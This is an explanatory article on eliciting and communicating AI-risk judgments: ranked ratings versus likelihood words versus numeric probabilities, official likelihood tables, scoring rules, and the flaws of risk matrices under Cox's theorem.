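# Ordinal Ratings, Likelihood Words and Numeric Probabilities in Judging AI Risk

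## What are the ways to ask how risky AI is?

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rest largely on human judgment, because the worst outcomes that people fear have not happened and there are no past cases to count. Governments, companies and researchers therefore ask people, usually experts, how likely and how bad various outcomes are. They ask for answers in three main response formats: ranked categories, such as a scale from 1 to 5; likelihood words, such as "unlikely" or "remote"; and numeric probabilities, such as 3%.

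Suppose a woman believes there is a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe, defined here as an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a million people before 2050. Her answer to a questionnaire depends on the response options it includes.

| Response format | What she sees | What she answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked category | A scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) | 1 |
| Likelihood word | A blank line after "How likely is it?" | "Very unlikely" |
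| Labelled bin (a word joined to a numeric range) | A list that begins with "very unlikely (under 10%)" | "Very unlikely (under 10%)" |
| Percentage | A box for a number from 0 to 100 | 3% |
| 1-in-X format | "A 1-in-__ chance" | 33 |

Her belief is the same in every row. But a colleague who put the chance at one in a million would also tick 1, and someone who agreed with her exactly might write "possible", since people differ widely in what they mean by such words. A reader can recover her 3% from the percentage or the 1-in-X answer, provided the wording of the question did not shift the number she gave.

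Real surveys mix these formats. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the second with 2,778 respondents. Respondents picked a labelled bin, such as "even chance (41-60%)", when asked whether AI progress could feed on itself, but typed any percentage they liked when asked whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University later asked their audience nearly the same extinction question with preset percentage bins, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The two sets of answers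 differ in population, date and slightly in question wording, as well as in format.

### What the 3% means

Probability has two common readings. On the frequency reading, it is the share of cases in which something happens, so 3% could mean that 3 of every 100 patients with some condition develop a complication. On the other reading, it is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something. There is no series of cases similar to AI catastrophe from which to calculate a share, so the woman's 3% can only be a degree of belief.

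A traditional way to define a numeric probability is with an imagined bet. Someone who believes an event is 3% likely should regard $3 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Her probabilities must also be consistent. If she gives 3% to a catastrophe before 2050, she must give 97% to no catastrophe before 2050 and at least 3% to a catastrophe before 2100.

Frequency wording can fail even on more familiar subjects than AI. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, needed about a thousand probabilities from two Dutch oncologists for a model of cancer of the oesophagus. They first asked the doctors to imagine a hundred patients with certain features and say how many would also have another. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the doctors could not picture a hundred such patients. Imaginary lotteries, similar to the bet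 above, took too long and often described rare or unethical situations. A direct question, "How likely is it that...?", worked when it was shown beside a vertical scale with both words and numbers. The doctors then gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour.

AI Impacts is open about wanting degrees of belief. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it warned of substantial uncertainties and asked respondents for their "current best guesses". In its later FAQ, it advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable forecasts.

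### What arithmetic the answers allow

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types by what their numbers stand for. One type, the nominal scale, only names categories, such as "cyberattack" and "loss of privacy" for kinds of AI risk. An analyst can count how many experts pick each category and report the most common choice, but neither category ranks above the other.

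An ordinal scale also puts the categories in order, but the distances between them are unknown. On a rating from 1 to 5, the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 2 to 3. Researchers can summarize such ratings with the median (the middle answer) but, strictly speaking, not with the mean. Any other five increasing numbers would label the categories just as well, and changing the numbers can change which of two risks has the higher average.

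An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Calendar years are an example that matters for AI, since many surveys ask when some milestone will arrive. The gap from 2040 to 2050 is as long as the gap from 2050 to 2060, so it makes sense to compute differences and means, but not to divide 2050 by 2040. Years from today form a ratio scale because their zero is real, so 20 years away is twice as far as 10.

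In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) apply the same levels of measurement to differences of opinion. They ask whether two schools of thought agree that x is greater than y, whether the schools agree that the gap between x and y is about as large as the gap between y and z, and whether anyone can multiply the values the schools give.

Numeric probabilities pass the last test. Zero means the event cannot happen, and 6% is twice 3%. So if the woman gives a 30% chance that somebody builds a certain kind of system, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, she can multiply the two to get her 3%. She can also multiply 3% by a million deaths to get an expected loss of 30,000 lives. Multiplying a likelihood rank of 1 by a severity rank of 5 gives 5, but the result doesn't measure deaths or any other quantity.

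Likelihood words alone form an ordinal scale at best. Van der Gaag and colleagues collected the seven Dutch expressions that people used most and asked other people to put them in order, which turned out to be fairly stable. To get distances, they ran a separate study in which people compared the expressions in pairs and judged how nearly the two conveyed the same probability. From those judgments they calculated a numeric scale that put "probable" near 85%, "expected" near 75% and "improbable" near 15%. Even so, two oncologists read "improbable" as 5% or less.

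### Likelihood, severity, concern and confidence

A question that asks about several things at once produces ambiguous answers, even with a good response format. In safety engineering, risk has two main parts. Likelihood is the chance that something happens by a stated date and under stated conditions, and severity is how much damage it does if it happens. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in treating risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A question like "How serious is the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, from 1 to 5?" leaves each respondent to decide how to combine the two. Someone thinking of constant petty theft and someone thinking of a rare collapse of the power grid may both answer 3.

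One way to ask experts how risky AI is is a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which respondents see a summary of each other's answers and reasons between rounds and may then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers sent the experts histograms of the ratings and the written reasons, without names. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of eminent colleagues, and sharing reasons helps resolve disagreements that come only from misread definitions.

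For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of giving a single severity rating. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses over five years. The points on each level gave its likelihood as a percentage, so an expert who saw a 3% chance of catastrophe would put 3 points on the top level.

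Averaging over the levels loses some of this information again. If one expert puts 40, 30, 20, 7 and 3 points on levels 1 to 5, and another puts 20, 57, 23, 0 and 0, both have a mean severity of 2.03, but only the first gives any chance to catastrophe, the top level. Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of the top level alongside the mean, so readers can see the difference.

Researchers can also ask experts how much concern a risk deserves. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI did this for eleven scenarios over the next thirty years, including AI-made misinformation and worsening inequality. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede that respondents might call a scenario concerning because it is especially likely, would be especially disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons. In a separate question, the Delphi experts also named their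 top three concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but all chose from the full list of concerns. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that people may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

A single probability does not record how confident a person is in her estimate. Two people can both answer 3% when one has studied the question for years and the other has just guessed, but a new piece of evidence would move their estimates by different amounts. Everyday speech makes it easy to confuse confidence with probability, since "I'm not confident that AI will cause a catastrophe" can mean either that the probability is low or that the speaker has no firm view of it.

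Ratings can pick up the same confusion. When the Delphi experts rated harm to AI systems themselves, several said their scores reflected doubts about how to apply a severity scale that had no place for such harm, not their view of how much the issue matters. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures and warned against reading the low scores as a judgment of the issue's importance. Doubt may also affect which format people choose. The Dutch oncologists told van der Gaag and colleagues that the less sure they were of a probability, the more they thought in words.

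### How to score a probability

Once the outcome is known, anyone can check a numeric probability against it, but to check an ordinal rating or a likelihood word, someone must first assign it a number.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 3% of the events to which she gives 3% happen, about 70% of those to which she gives 70%, and so on. The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time: take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 3%:

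- the event does not happen: (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009
- the event happens: (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409

Some researchers, Karger and colleagues among them, use a version that is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and have different Brier scores. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21, while a forecaster who predicted every day correctly with certainty would score 0.

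The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports r, her expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². This simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest, and therefore best, when r equals p. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score does little to separate low probabilities, where many judgments of AI catastrophe lie. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so people who disagreed by a factor of thirty get nearly the same score. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). This score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. If the event happens,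 3% scores about −3.5 and 0.1% about −6.9, while 0% scores minus infinity, which no other forecasts can offset. If the event does not happen, the logarithmic score also does little to separate low forecasts.

### Why the answers are hard to check

Scoring rules can't be applied to most questions about AI catastrophe for a long time. Karger and colleagues point out that the questions most useful for policy may take decades to resolve. If AI did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 3% and one who said 0.1% will both have expected that outcome, and it will shift the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only about 3%.

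The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how long it can take to check forecasts. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) forecast threats to humanity over short and long horizons. Only 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch comes due in 2030. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-run questions would show whose long-run judgments to trust, but so far the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run judgments is close to zero. A link could still appear, because 38 questions are not many and simply predicting "no change" did well on them.

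Karger and colleagues suggest getting feedback sooner through a method they call reciprocal scoring. Skilled forecasters split into teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. They get their scores in days, even when the event is decades away. But the scores measure agreement, so two teams with the same blind spot would both do well.

A few questions have nearer deadlines. The Delphi study's five-year horizon ends in September 2030, when counts of deaths and financial losses could settle part of what the experts judged. Someone would still have to judge whether other thresholds for catastrophe, such as "authoritarian lock-in", had been met, and whether AI was the cause. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

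## What do people mean by "likely" and "unlikely"?

Anyone who wants to check a likelihood word against events has to guess the number behind it. In March 1951 US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

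Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), describes how he and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. So they started from the numbers and settled on five levels:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
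| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

"Unlikely" counted as a synonym for "probably not", so someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% would have to write "almost certainly not" instead.

Kent kept "possible" off the scale and wanted analysts to save it for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds they could not estimate. They were never to add an adjective to the word, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

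### The numbers people attach to the words

For a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who translated each expression into a percentage chance from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard at 60–80%, and "unlikely" met it at 10–30%. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not, and the bulk of the answers for "serious possibility" ranged from 25% to 95%. The policy officers, who read intelligence reports, consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts, who wrote them.

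Psychologists and statisticians have since repeated the exercise many times. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, but the average probability they gave most expressions varied only modestly from study to study.

Individuals differ widely around these averages. Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 study was one of the few that could separate disagreement between people from one person's changes of mind. Individuals were relatively consistent, according to Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), so much of the variation comes from different people using the same word to mean different things.

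The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *CAPphrase* (2026). It had 5,174 participants, each of whom gave a number from 0 to 100 for 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the medians and the range that covers the middle 80% of answers. Some of them are:

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
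| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated native speakers of English, so the general public may disagree more. Still, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" fall within the ranges Wark found some sixty years earlier.

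Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding a word like "very" roughly halves the distance between a term's probability and the nearer end of the scale. This rule fits Kucharski's data well. "Unlikely" has a mean of 19%, so "highly unlikely" should have a mean of about 9.5%, and the actual mean is 9.2%. "Likely" has a mean of 72.6%, so "highly likely" should have a mean of about 86%, and the actual mean is 85.3%.

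The probabilities people assign to opposite phrases don't always add up to 100%. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), a study of 188 people and 41 phrases, found that "quite likely" meant 79% on average, but "quite unlikely" meant 11%, not 21%. On those figures, a reader would put the chance of a catastrophe at 11% if told that it is quite unlikely, but at 21% if told that the world will quite likely avoid it.

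"Possible" is the main exception to the agreement on averages. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools the answers of 2,663 people and gets a mean of 46%. That mean fits hardly anyone's usage well, because people tend to split into one group that puts "possible" near zero and another near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Across the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), the word ranged from 17% to 89%.

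Kent had already seen that "possible" has two senses. In logic and science, it means only that the chance is above zero. In conversation, it often means a low chance, somewhere below "probable". Someone using the logical sense has no particular number in mind, so they may choose the middle of the scale. Kent's own range for "possible" was 10% to 90%, which the scoring rules in Wark's survey would have turned into 50%. A scientist who calls an AI catastrophe "possible", meaning only that she cannot rule it out, may therefore lead some readers to think the chance is about 50%.

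### What changes a word's meaning

The same person also gives a word different numbers in different sentences. One influence is the base rate, which is how often the kind of event being described happens. Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that people take a word to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. So "a slight chance" of rain in London suggests a higher number than "a slight chance" of an earthquake there.

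This is awkward for AI catastrophe, which has no agreed base rate. Readers have to supply their own. Someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction will probably take "unlikely" to mean a fraction of a percent, and someone who already worries about it may think of 20%. The word then does least to inform the people who disagree most. Something similar happens with climate change, where David Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of official likelihood words varied with their politics and their beliefs about the climate. (Language models' readings also shift with what the model already believes about the statement, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*.)

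People also take a likelihood word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, even if it is no more common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found in 2006 that people gave "possible" a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent in the study. Ulmer and colleagues connect this with tact. Speakers often soften bad news, so listeners assume that the truth is worse than the words suggest.

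An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented and extremely severe. The low base rate should lower the probability a reader assigns to a word like "likely", and the severity should raise it. A writer cannot know which effect will be stronger for a given reader.

Words also differ in direction, meaning whether they draw attention to the event or to its absence. Someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is 3% could honestly say either "There is a small chance that AI will cause a catastrophe" or "It is unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe." The first makes people think of ways it could happen, while the second makes them think of reasons it won't.

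The choice of phrase can affect decisions even when it does not change the probability people infer. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its effect was "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two phrases the same probability. A risk assessor who writes "unlikely" may therefore be recommending inaction without meaning to. Kent noticed this problem with a 30% chance, which he considered highly significant when the event was important. An analyst who followed his chart and wrote "improbable" would sound much more negative than she intended, so he advised using a few more words.

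### The official tables

Several organisations now publish tables that give each word a probability range, as Kent wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has one. In the United States, *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to choose from fixed sets of terms, and *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists the ranges. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's table.

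| Word | IPCC | US intelligence | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | over 90% |

British intelligence has its own table, the probability yardstick. It defines "highly likely" as 80–90%, according to the radio programme *More or Less*, while NATO, to which Britain belongs, uses the phrase for anything over 90%. The yardstick also defines "realistic possibility" as 40–50%. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that this phrase produced more disagreement than any other in the quiz.

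A US analyst who sees a 40% chance of an attack must call it "unlikely", but an IPCC author would describe the same probability as "about as likely as not". Most readers have never seen either table. In Kucharski's quiz, at least nine people in ten put "unlikely" at 30% or less, so they would underestimate the analyst's 40%.

The tables also barely distinguish among the low probabilities that matter for catastrophes. NATO has a single term for everything under 10%. The lowest US term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so chances below 1% have no term. The IPCC has "exceptionally unlikely" for chances under 1%, but that term covers both 0.5% and one in a million.

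Committees wrote most of these tables. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) instead based its ranges on how people already read the words, choosing those that would produce the most agreement. Its table for climate science did better than the IPCC's. But this method cannot provide words for extreme probabilities if people don't already read any words that way. Wintle and colleagues found that people's average readings of the most extreme words are less extreme than the official definitions, and suggest that some words may have to be reserved for ranges like 0–1%. Even "almost no chance" meant 10% or more to at least a tenth of the people in Kucharski's quiz.

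### Do the tables work?

Readers may know a table that assigns probabilities to likelihood words and still not use it. In an early study, 23 NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia" and gave a probability for each. *Perception of Probability Words* recounts the study and quotes the conclusion that the officers were not using Kent's scale "even though they were familiar with it".

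In a series of experiments, Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports that used its likelihood terms and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also consult the table, and some saw the range next to the word, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues summarize, people's best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time without the table, 19% with it and 30% with the range in the sentence. When the table was behind a link, people opened it only about one time in eight. Putting the range in the sentence also helped in an international survey, which had over 11,000 participants in 24 countries according to Ho and colleagues.

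Even 30% is low, perhaps partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, but "very likely" starts at 90%, so a reasonable person could assume that "likely" stops there.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the US intelligence ranges, which do not overlap. They recruited 924 people, about half of them Australian, and gave everyone the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. Another could click to open the table of ranges, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth had the range in brackets in the text. For each sentence, people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers meant.

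The main measure was overlap. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin also asked whether the word is needed at all. They showed NATO's table to people from Canada and the United States, then had them read an analyst's forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, for other participants, die). The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely", the matching range of numbers, or both. The agreement figures below exclude 300 of the 1,202 participants, who saw a version of NATO's table without numbers.

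| Experiment | What readers saw | Best estimate in official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | Word only | 59% | 32% |
| | Word, with table behind a link | 64% | 39% |
| | Word, with range on mouse-over | 65% | 40% |
| | Word and range in brackets | 82% | 66% |
| Mandel and Irwin | Word only | 40% | 40% |
| | Word and range | 69% | 72% |
| | Range only | 69% | 75% |

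The overlap figures can't be compared between the two experiments, because Mandel and Irwin did not penalize people for giving a narrower range than the official one. But within each experiment, putting the numbers in the sentence raised the overlap by far the most. Fewer than half of Wintle's participants used the link or the mouse-over, and even those who did reached an overlap of only 44% (link) and 49% (mouse-over).

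People who see "likely (55–80%)" and answer "55 to 80" have only copied what is in front of them, but that should suit a writer who wants readers to end up with her number. The copying is a stronger argument against including the word, which added nothing measurable in Mandel and Irwin's experiment and may even do harm. Knapp and colleagues found in 2016 that people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when they read "common" as well.

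Surprisingly, people who saw only words gave almost the same median estimate for "likely" and "unlikely", about 50%, although they had just seen a table that put the two words on opposite sides of 50%. More than a third of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. About one in ten answered 50% and gave no range, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people do not translate such words into numbers at all.

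This probably overstates the confusion in ordinary reading. The forecast was about "half" of the civilians, which may have suggested 50% to people who had no other number. Wintle's participants clearly distinguished the two words, giving average best estimates of 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely".

### The case for words

Experts tend to avoid numbers, even though numbers seem to communicate probabilities much better than words. Several studies have found that people prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, which psychologists call the communication mode preference paradox. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

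Speakers have some selfish reasons for preferring words to numbers. Words take less effort, and Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that people may also like them because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. A better reason is that words let people express a vague belief without making it sound exact. Someone who feels that an AI catastrophe is improbable, and has no more exact belief than that, would have to invent a figure like 3%, but she can say "very unlikely" without claiming more than she thinks.

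Mandel and Irwin's data allow a partial test of whether words convey more vagueness than numbers. If they do, readers should give wider ranges when they see only words. The gap between readers' lowest and highest estimates averaged about 32 points, with no significant difference between the formats. This suggests that people who want to be vague can do so with numbers, but the numbers in this experiment were ranges, and a single figure might not convey as much uncertainty.

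A range can also show how vague the speaker's belief is, which neither a word nor a single number can. An expert on a risk could say "2% to 4%" where someone guessing would say "0.1% to 20%". But when an analyst writes "likely (60–90%)", using an official table, the range defines the word. Readers can easily mistake it for her own uncertainty about the event, even when she is quite sure that the chance is close to 65%.

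Readers tend to interpret ranges in line with what they already believe, though adding a best estimate reduces this. Ranges are also hard to calculate with. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports four experiments in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities, as someone might when estimating the chance of a chain of events that ends in disaster. Both intelligence analysts and other people were more accurate and more consistent with single numbers than with words. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 were no better than words.

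In both of the large experiments, people with weaker numerical skills were also worse at matching the official meanings of the words. This weakens another defence of words, that many people are bad with numbers. Readers of a table of words still need to understand probability, and they also have to remember the vocabulary.

The preference for words is not fixed either. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in medicine and intelligence analysis in which speakers tended to prefer numbers, and in medicine more serious consequences strengthened that preference. From 2004 to 2011 Alan Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit add scores out of ten to its forecasts, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the scores and that the unit paid more attention to its judgments as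 a result. He was describing his own programme and had no comparison group, so the benefits are uncertain, but the analysts kept using the scores for eight years.

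## What does an ordinal rating keep and what does it lose?

An ordinal rating keeps the order of two risks, unless both get the same rating, but loses the size of the difference between them. The order is enough for some jobs, such as picking out the risks that nearly everyone rated highly.

Problems arise when people calculate with ratings as if they were amounts. Krisper (2021) remarks in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that the same step seems plausible once the categories have numbers. Organisations number the categories differently. Five levels might run from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1, from −2 to 2, or through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

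### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each pair of a likelihood category and a severity category. An organisation typically uses one like this:

1. It divides likelihood and severity into bands, usually between three and eight of each according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, and numbers the bands. Some matrices define the bands with numeric ranges, others only with words.
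2. It colours the cells. Green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor and reduce if possible", and red means that someone must reduce the risk.
3. Experts list what could go wrong and choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each item.
4. The two bands pick out a cell, which has a colour and often a score. The score is usually the likelihood number times the severity number.
5. The organisation ranks the risks by score or colour and deals with the highest first.

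The scoring rule can be arbitrary. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6, with no reason given for either. Wall describes the score as a product, but the numbers in the grid are weighted sums.

In one example matrix, likelihood band 1 is under 1%, band 2 is 1–10% and band 3 is 10–50%. Severity band 3 is 1–99 deaths and band 4 is 100 to 1 million deaths.

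| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12% (band 3) | 9% (band 2) |
| Deaths if it happens | 90 (band 3) | 900,000 (band 4) |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Expected deaths | 10.8 | 81,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected deaths are 7,500 times higher. B would cause 10,000 times as many deaths as A, but its severity number is only 4/3 as large. B's probability is a quarter lower than A's, while its likelihood number is a third lower. If the organisation added the numbers instead of multiplying them, A and B would tie at 6. If it still multiplied them but labelled the top severity band 5 instead of 4, which would keep the bands in the same order, B would rank first with 10 to A's 9.

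Risks with the same score can also be very different. A 1% chance of 100 deaths has an expected toll of one death and falls in the same cell as B.

Ordinal ratings would compare risks better if each band, for both likelihood and severity, covered amounts ten times larger than the band below. The band numbers would then behave like logarithms, so adding them would be roughly equivalent to multiplying the probability by the damage. Two risks with the same total could still differ in expected loss by a factor of up to 100, and a risk whose total is one point higher may have the lower expected loss. But if the totals differ by two points or more, the risk with the higher total always has the higher expected loss, as long as no band is open-ended.

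Multiplying the band numbers distorts the ranking of risks. With tenfold bands, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 covers the same range of expected losses as one with 3 and 3, and both add up to 6. Their products, however, are 5 and 9, so multiplication ranks rare catastrophes below middling risks without good reason. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the numbers in his own example but wrongly says that multiplying them would give the same results for setting priorities.

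A defender could reply that expected deaths are not the only sensible measure of risk. Wall argues that a decision also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which neither likelihood nor severity records. But most people who depart from expected deaths give catastrophes extra weight, which would put B even further ahead of A.

### Cox's argument

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The matrix gives many pairs the same rating even when one risk is far larger, which Cox called range compression, and it ranks other pairs in the wrong order.

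Krisper retells an example from Cox in which a risk matrix from a US military safety standard ranks two hazards in the wrong order. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a ten-pound spill as at least marginal. The second machine therefore gets a "high" rating and the first a "medium", although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

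Errors like this become systematic when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's simplest case. Frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing "low" from "high". A risk gets a high rating if it is high on both scales, a medium rating if it is high on only one, and a low rating if it is low on both.

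Now suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, and its size (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, but its size is 0.14. Every risk rated low has a size of at least 0.125, and every risk rated medium is smaller than that. Cox calls such cases "worse than useless" because the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

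Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, uses of a risk matrix, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since everyday errors are common and nobody has yet seen a catastrophe.

Cox then asked what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors, taking the size of a risk to be probability times severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out his three conditions:

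- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose probability and severity both rise gradually cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green and lets the intermediate colour absorb the mixed cells.

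These conditions rule out most patterns. On a graph with severity along the bottom and probability up the side, risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher probability must go with a lower severity, but the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Red and green cells can't share an edge, because the curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. Cells in the lowest likelihood row or the lowest severity column can't be red either, because those bands go down to zero and contain risks as small as any in the green corner.

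If a matrix meets all three conditions, its lowest row and lowest column must be entirely green, and no cell in the next row or column can be red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours then has only one possible pattern, with five green cells, three yellow and one red, which is in the highest row and column. A 4×4 matrix has seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

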